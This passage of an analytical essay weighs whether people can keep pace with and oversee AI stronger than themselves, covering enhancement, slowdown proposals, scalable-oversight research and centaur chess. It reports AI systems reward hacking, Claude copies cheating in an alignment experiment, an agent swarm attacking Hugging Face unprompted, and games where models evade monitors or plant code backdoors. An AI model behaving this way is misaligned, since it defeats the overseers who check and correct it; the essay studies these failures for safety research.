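Gene editing could in principle go further, because it could introduce useful variants that neither parent has, but it is a long way from doing so. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing therapy they had designed to correct a single mutation in his liver cells. Intelligence, by contrast, depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, and many of them act while the brain is developing. Editing an adult's genes may therefore come too late to help much, even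 if doctors could safely reach enough brain cells.

Selecting or editing embryos would take at least a generation to have an effect. A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047. If AI time horizons doubled every seven months until then, they would double 34 times and grow about 20 billion-fold. This isn't a useful forecast, but it shows how slow the genetic route is. That route could affect the gap only if AI progress nearly stopped for decades. Some advocates, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and suggest that enhanced people might then be able to work out how to make it safe.

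Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person does. The copy could run faster than a biological brain and benefit from each new generation of computers, so in theory it could keep up with AI. In 2025, the American research programme MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times the volume, and a wiring map alone doesn't show how each connection behaves. Even a successful emulation would close the gap only for the copy, and people with ordinary brains would then be behind emulations as well as AI.

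### Comparing AI with people who have tools

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that biology doesn't set a fixed limit on human ability, and they reject the assumption made so far that ability sits inside one person's head. People today have much the same brains as people a few thousand years ago, yet they can fly, cure infections and predict the weather because they have better tools, more knowledge and institutions that let them work together. A chart on which AI climbs past a flat line marked "human" therefore leaves out most of what makes people capable. If AI becomes another tool that people control, human ability rises with it.

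They also doubt that AI can do much better than people at many real tasks. Chess is an exception, because its rules are fixed and calculation matters so much. In other areas, chance limits how well anyone can do. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit much from a new technology.

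OpenAI's agents have had modest success on real research tasks, which gives this view some support. But slow adoption only delays the effects of a capability gap, and those agents are improving quickly.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, disputes that AI is spreading slowly and that people are close to the limits of what is possible. Their doubt about the limits seems reasonable. A task can involve a lot of luck and still leave room for someone better, and it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had brought people close to the maximum ability for work like running a company or designing a drug.

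Another problem with comparing people and AI is that the result depends on which tool the person uses. Suppose a person scores 70 on a test and an AI scores 85. A spreadsheet might raise the person's score to 78, but the AI can use a spreadsheet too, and if that raises its score to 92, the gap has hardly changed. If the person's tool is the AI itself, the gap disappears, because the person can score 85 by copying its answers, even without understanding anything on the test.

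So "people with tools" can't show that people will keep up unless the people contribute something the AI doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that contribution to be control, with more and more human work consisting of deciding what AI should do, setting limits and monitoring the results. On that view, a person can be in charge of AI without being better than it at the task, just as a building's owner doesn't need to be a better engineer than the one who designed it. But the owner can rely on other engineers, building inspectors and courts. For the argument to hold, people would need comparable checks on AI, and those checks would have to keep working when the AI is better than everyone doing the checking.

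### Slowing AI down on purpose

People would have more time to learn, enhance themselves or build those institutions if AI improved more slowly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, both signed it. The signatories want the option to slow down, but they aren't asking anyone to use it yet. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody currently has the means to slow everyone down together.

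Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

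Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

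His best argument is that a slowdown would be useful now, whereas in 2023 it would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to use the time for more careful operations, alignment research, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

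Other industry leaders welcomed the essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports support from Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hassabis had already proposed an industry-wide body that would test the most advanced models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

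So far, these are mostly statements of intent. President Trump dismissed the concerns and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, the analyst Carolina Milanesi notes that a reputation for safety is part of Anthropic's pitch to investors before its planned share listing. That's a reason to give the company's actions more weight than its statements, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

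A more serious objection is that the proposal is too weak to achieve its purpose. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the US, which limits how much time he can gain. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small.

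A slowdown might make AI safe enough without stopping the capability gap from growing. Suppose it stretched the doubling time of AI time horizons from four months to eight. Over two years, horizons would grow eightfold instead of 64-fold, but the gap would still widen. Amodei himself expects that progress "will still seem fast". AI systems would keep the lead they already have, and people would not become more capable just because the next model came later. If developers lifted the limits after a few years, they might quickly make up the lost progress using the computing power and ideas they had built up in the meantime.

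People would mainly gain more time with each generation of AI. After someone spent six months learning to work with a new model, horizons would be 1.7 times as long as when they started, instead of 2.8 times. Researchers could finish studying how people use a model before a very different one replaced it, and schools and employers could act on the results.

This benefit depends on what slows down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to release what they develop. In that case, the gap between people and the strongest AI would grow as fast as before, while almost everyone practised on older and weaker systems. People would have longer to get used to each public model, but would then face a bigger jump when a company released the next one.

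## The case that oversight can scale across the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI systems that outperform them. To do that, people have to tell good work from bad without being able to do the work themselves. Researchers call methods for this "scalable oversight." They are hopeful because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and AI systems can help with the checking.

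For many tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm the finished grid in a couple of minutes. This isn't true of every task, though. A subtle bug can take longer to find than the program took to write, and the only sure check on a ten-year business plan is to wait ten years. So people will most need AI's help on the tasks where they are least able to judge its quality.

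Bad checking is especially harmful during training, because developers often reward a model for answers that a human or AI judge approves. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model learns to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. After a while, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

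### Scoring supervisors against experts

Nobody can yet test oversight on an AI that is better than every expert, so researchers use a stand-in called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra suggested it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022. Researchers pick a task that the AI does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts do the task with the AI's help, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'. For example, people with no medical training might use an AI to answer medical questions, and doctors would grade the results. If their answers are nearly as good as the doctors' own, the oversight method has let them get good work out of a system they couldn't have judged unaided.

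*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test at Google DeepMind, on a job that AI companies need done. Crowd workers judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and more careful raters supplied the correct labels. The workers were right 75.1% of the time on average, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences out of 1,918 where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the workers the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%, 3.6 points above the AI alone.

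Evidence alone helped workers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. After the workers had practised, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Companies would therefore have to keep retesting how they help their supervisors.

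### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater gets a reward for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

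Suppose an AI claims to have added up 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time for only a few sums. A second AI says the total is wrong. The first has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, so the second AI picks that half and the first has to split it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten small additions and caught a mistake in a sum of 1,024 numbers.

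Few real arguments can be divided this neatly. In the 2018 paper, the debaters helped a judge with a limited view of an image to classify it by revealing information about it. Later experiments mostly used reading comprehension, with a passage that only the debaters could see. In the first of these, short debates between people didn't help the judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models did help weaker judges, and that judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

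When the passage is hidden from the judge, though, debaters can help just by quoting it. Kenton led an earlier study, also in 2024, that let the judge see everything. In that study, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for results like these in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model both proposed an answer and acted as critic, and the weaker model judged. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

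In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally, but it plausibly does, and developers could test for both conditions before relying on a particular judge.

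*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence about human judges. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

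The starting figure is below 50% because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, while guessing would get 46. So debate corrected a fair number of false beliefs but left people only slightly more accurate than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by how confident they were, raised accuracy to 65.3%. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

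Debate may be more useful in training than in one-off decisions. In the maths experiment, Kenton's team added a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, while the critic received the rest. A single model learned both roles. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two results.

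A two-point gain in accuracy is small, but with the critic the accuracy also lasted instead of declining as training went on. Developers without an answer key would need this because they wouldn't know when to stop training. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so it was supervising a model that had become better than it was. The result depended on a word limit, however. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured.

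### AI-written critiques

A critique is a one-turn debate. One AI gives an answer, and a second AI (or another copy of the first) lists what is wrong with it. A person then checks whether those objections are correct before accepting or rejecting the answer, so they don't have to find the mistakes themselves.

OpenAI researchers led by William Saunders showed in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained models to critique AI-written code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these models caught more bugs than unaided people, and evaluators preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. The models also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

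The critics also sometimes invented bugs. A person working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone, but Jain and colleagues note that the team still didn't outperform the AI overall.

Critiques take few resources to produce and may provide most of the benefit of debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judges did just as well. Where critics helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct answers as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

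Saunders's team also found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to critique. If critics improve faster than answers become hard to criticise, this method will keep working as models get stronger. Otherwise it will gradually stop working, probably without anyone noticing at first, because the critiques will still sound sensible.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

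Weak-to-strong training is a way to study what happens when a supervisor's judgments are not very good and nobody can help it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023, using a weak model to represent people and a strong model to represent a superhuman AI. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes. The researchers train the strong model on those labels and test it against the correct answers. They also train a second copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done.

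The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. If the student only matches its teacher, PGR is 0.

Burns's team found that the student usually did better than its teacher. This can happen because a strong model has already learned a lot about most tasks, so it mainly uses the labels to work out which task to do. Random mistakes by the teacher give the student no pattern to copy, but if the teacher always approves confident-sounding answers, the student can learn to sound confident.

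Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the best result so far. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, neither of which they had seen before. But the method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model.

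Some copies of Claude also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the result. An AI more capable than the people checking it might cheat in ways they would miss.

High average scores can also hide the most dangerous failures. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on exactly the examples its weak teacher doesn't understand. Researchers can find those cases now because they have the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman AI wouldn't have.

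### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test one or two sizes of gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how success depends on the size of the gap. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Models play both roles against one another and earn a separate Elo rating in each. The researchers measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

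They propose that a model's rating in a particular game, E, depends on its general rating, g, like this:

- E = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁, a player is too weak for differences in general ability to matter, as with toddlers playing chess. Above g₂, a player has mastered the game and more general ability doesn't help, as with noughts and crosses. In between, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game.

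To check this, they used a version of Nim in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11 and 16. They asked language models to write programs that play the game, then had the programs compete. The ratings followed the predicted shape, flat for the weakest models, then rising, then flat again once models had found the winning strategy. The fit was rougher among the weaker models.

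They then tested four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of success when the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. With a gap that size, voters on Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | What the Guard does | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
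|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guards; debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards; Houdinis stay about level | 9.4% |

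Debate's success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than guessing because a judge who flips a coin wins half the time. In the other games, a random Guard would almost never win, so a 10% success rate reflects some real skill. As the gap grows beyond 400 points, success generally falls further, and in Debate it settles near 50%.

In three of the four games, general ability helped the supervisor more than the system it was supervising (third column). In Backdoor Code, the exception, stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. The low success rates apply to a supervisor whose ability stays fixed while the AI's grows, which is roughly the position people are in. They don't mean that a stronger AI is always harder to supervise.

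### Splitting a large gap into small steps

The main proposal for dealing with a large gap is what Engels's team call nested scalable oversight, and the success rates in the table already include it. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model is trusted to supervise the next, and so on. People would have to supervise only the weakest AI in the chain.

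Every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, where both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − h)/400))]ⁿ

G is the total gap in general ability and n is the number of steps. h is the supervisor's head start, meaning how far its rating in the game exceeds that of the model it supervises when the two are equal in general ability. A task that is easier to check than to cheat at has a large h. For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

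| Steps | Each step, no head start | Whole chain, no head start | Each step, 400-point head start | Whole chain, 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 24% | 0.3% | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 36% | 0.03% | 85% | 27% |

With no head start, smaller steps lower the overall chance of success. Each step is easier, but not by enough to make up for having to succeed more often. With a head start of 400 points, four steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%, but eight steps are too many. Engels and colleagues show that when a task strongly favours the supervisor, the best step size approaches 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points.

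A one-in-three chance of success is still far too low for controlling a dangerous AI. With a head start of 1,200 points, the same four steps would succeed 98.7% of the time. Finding tasks that favour the supervisor therefore matters more than choosing the right number of steps. This is a good reason to keep working on critiques and debate, which are meant to make checking easier.

Even a small risk adds up if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If every generation had a 10% chance of escaping oversight for good, developers would have less than a 50% chance of still being in control after seven generations.

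The formula treats the steps as independent, which they might not be. A supervisor could pass a blind spot on to every later model and ruin the whole chain. But each success might also make the next one more likely. The games tested only single steps, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the AI judging it would also get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would be wrong on about four questions. If they learned the same misconceptions from similar data, they might both be wrong on the same 20, and the judge would approve every wrong answer.

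Real models are somewhere in between. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes a 2025 study that found AI judges prefer their own answers. This preference is mostly legitimate, because models that answer well also tend to judge well, but it is harmful on questions the judge itself gets wrong.

Using different AI models as judges helps. When Carro and colleagues had seven different models discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven judges were copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The copies tended to join the majority whether or not it was right.

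People also judge differently from AI. In the fact-checking experiment, human accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI found difficult, which accounted for the whole benefit of combining the two. This is probably the best argument for keeping people involved after AI has become the better judge on average. The argument holds only while people can still check things for themselves, a skill they could lose without practice.

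### Arguments too long to check

In the example of the 1,024 numbers, the second AI could find the faulty half by doing the addition itself. With a long and complicated argument, it might be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is at fault. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The problem undermines the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

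Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a fix in 2025. One AI breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without having to pinpoint the flaw. This theoretical result gives researchers something to build, but doesn't yet show that real models would argue this way or that real judges could follow the arguments.

A simpler option is to make the exchange easier to read. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did about 3% worse, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict in debate. Word limits also help, but a critic can't properly explain some complicated mistakes in 150 words.

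### AI systems that persuade better than people

A judge is only useful if the better argument wins, and AI systems are now very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and researched them in advance. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

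Practising against the AI didn't help much. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they argued with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they were 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. Go professionals improved a lot by studying superhuman programs, but they had years to do it.

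The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accuracy made little difference. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned just as much.

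The effect also appeared in a separate experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The changes in political opinion mostly faded within five to ten months, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring about elections but not about oversight, because a supervisor who approves something dangerous may not have months to reconsider.

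Supporters of debate can reply that these people heard only one side. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and already consider it a bad way to supervise AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several experiments in which a lone adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than with a debate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in one 2024 study agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent argues back, and Khan's team found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

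This is a good reply, but most people who use AI at work ask one model and read one answer, which is consultancy, so they would have to change how they work to benefit from debate. An easier protection is to ask the AI for evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking experiment, or to limit how much it can write. Both limits give up some of what the AI knows so that the person can still think about what it says.

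### From games to real work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, such as maths problems, programming puzzles and reading quizzes, because researchers couldn't otherwise tell whether the supervisor was right. The games are even simpler. Engels and colleagues point out that their backdoors were often obvious to people, that pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping, and that their models deceived the Guard because a prompt told them to. Real oversight could be easier or harder than in the games, so the percentages from the games are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting whether any will succeed.

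Supporters can fairly answer that new safety methods have to start with problems people can score. Fact-checking Gemini's answers is real work, and people and AI together did it better than either alone. But checking a sentence against a web page is about the easiest kind of checking. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and they were able to judge this because designing evaluations is their job. Debate, critiques and weak-to-strong training have hardly been tried on tasks like designing evaluations, where supervisors without that experience would need them most.

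Sandwiching could fill some of this gap. Researchers could have junior staff assess AI-written research plans with the help of critiques, and compare their assessments with those of senior colleagues. That would work as long as the senior colleagues are better judges than the AI. Once they aren't, nobody can check the junior staff's assessments, and people would have to trust a method because it had worked across smaller gaps.

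## What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess players have had a partner better than every human expert for about 20 years, while oversight researchers have to use stand-ins for such an AI. Chess therefore has the longest record of what people add to a program as it pulls ahead of them. For a few years around 2005, a person and a computer together could probably beat a computer alone. Many people believe this is still true, but there is much less evidence for it now.

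### Kasparov's lesson

In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a program before choosing a move. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes the intended division of labour, in which the program would calculate and check for mistakes while the player supplied strategy and long-term plans. In the first match, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. Kasparov lost his large advantage in calculation once both players had a program to calculate for them.

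Freestyle chess had even fewer rules. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments open to people, programs and teams of both. The mixed teams became known as centaurs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament using three computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at getting their programs to look deeply into a position and at comparing the answers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

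One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, since a team can win by luck. But Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, which found that players' own chess ability predicted their results less well once they had strong engines (chess programs). So Kasparov was probably right about who did well in freestyle chess.

But his lesson holds only if the engines make mistakes and disagree with one another, because comparing them doesn't help otherwise. As engines make fewer mistakes, people using even an excellent process have fewer to find.

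### Teams against computers alone

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that human-computer teams, or centaurs, consistently won the freestyle tournaments even though the best engines were already superhuman. But tournament wins depend on who enters. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves instead, in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

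Regan took 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, each at least 100 moves long. He analysed the positions with Stockfish 4, a stronger engine that came out in 2013, so none of the players could have used it. This fixed a weakness in his earlier study, in which he had judged the moves with a version of Rybka, an engine that many of the freestyle teams had also used. A team's moves might have matched Rybka's just because the team had the same software.

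Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move. They would have taken about 50 if the two groups had been equally good. But when Regan ranked the performances by average error, the teams took slightly less than their expected share.

These results are compatible because a team can choose Stockfish's move more often than a computer does and still have a larger average error, if the team's other moves are worse. Suppose each plays 100 moves. The team chooses Stockfish's move 60 times, and its other 40 moves are each worse by 0.2 pawns (a pawn is the usual unit for a chess advantage), so its average error is 0.08 pawns. The computer chooses Stockfish's move only 50 times, but its other 50 moves are each worse by 0.1 pawns, so its average error is 0.05 pawns.

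Average error is probably a better guide to who would win than how often a player's moves match Stockfish's, because many positions have two or three moves of nearly equal value and it hardly matters which one a player picks. The match rate may also favour teams that consulted several engines, since a move that several engines recommend is more likely to be the one Stockfish recommends.

However, the comparison of errors was a little unfair to the teams. Regan attributes their shortfall to one set of engine matches, run by a testing group called CEGT, that scored much better on this measure than the other computer games. The engines in those matches had two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. So the teams were probably at least level with computers under similar conditions, and may have been somewhat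 better, even though their human members would have lost almost every game to those computers on their own.

### When a program does the choosing

In 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen explained in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that the human partner usually hadn't added much chess judgment. The human had mostly decided which program to trust when two gave conflicting advice, and this stopped being worthwhile once the engines became strong enough.

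The choice began to matter again when AlphaZero arrived, because it plays on very different principles from Stockfish, but by then people no longer had to make it themselves. Tom Zahavy and his colleagues at DeepMind trained up to ten versions of AlphaZero to play different strategies and had a program switch between them. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, and it also did better on puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose that ordinary engines get wrong.

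The two amateurs' example is less reassuring now, because their skill was in managing several programs, and it turned out that a program could do that too.

### Correspondence chess

People still team up with engines in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use any engine.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, about how he worked. Morrow would play out the engine's suggested plan, assess the resulting positions and go back to look for alternatives. He had the engine analyse his own ideas, as well as moves that neither he nor the engine had examined, and kept notes sorted by the type of piece that moved. He was still using a 2008 computer. He thought someone who simply copied a powerful engine could get a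 fairly good rating but wouldn't reach the top.

Morrow also conceded that draws were becoming more common. He predicted that in 25 years a cautious player with the best engine and a good database would effectively play perfect chess. Top players seem well ahead of that schedule. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, was organising an event to test a new scoring system because the usual tie-breaks didn't work with so many draws.

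The world championship finals show the same trend. The table combines results from ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* with reports on the 32nd. In each final, 17 players played 16 games each.

| Final | Years | Winner's score | Winner's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 9 | 2 |

Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final on a tie-break after four players tied on nine points, according to MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ*. Of the 136 games, 119 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17, according to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%. One of Edwards's two wins followed a trivial blunder that, according to The Spectator Australia, must have been a clerical error. Edwards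 spent thousands of hours trying to win another game but failed.

Ten players shared the title in the 33rd final, which ended in 2025. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. A month later there were nine wins, apparently because Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, had died with games unfinished.

Edwards thinks winning the title took more than having the best computers. In *USA’s Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes his new opening ideas and long-term manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He considers engines weak at planning over many moves when the structure of the position is fixed. But he worries about what his experience means for other fields. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he uses a game from the final to show how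 hard it has become to win at all.

So many draws make it hard to tell whether he is right about his own contribution. They could mean that people no longer add anything, or that people still have good ideas but an opponent with an engine defends too well for those ideas to win. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so games between two nearly perfect players rarely show which is better. An engine playing alone in these finals would help show which explanation is right, but every entrant is a person with an engine.

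Either way, a person has little left to gain at the top of correspondence chess and more to lose, because they can still overrule a program's good move or copy it down wrongly. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel", because changing an already excellent move can make it much worse but hardly any better.

### A simulated centaur

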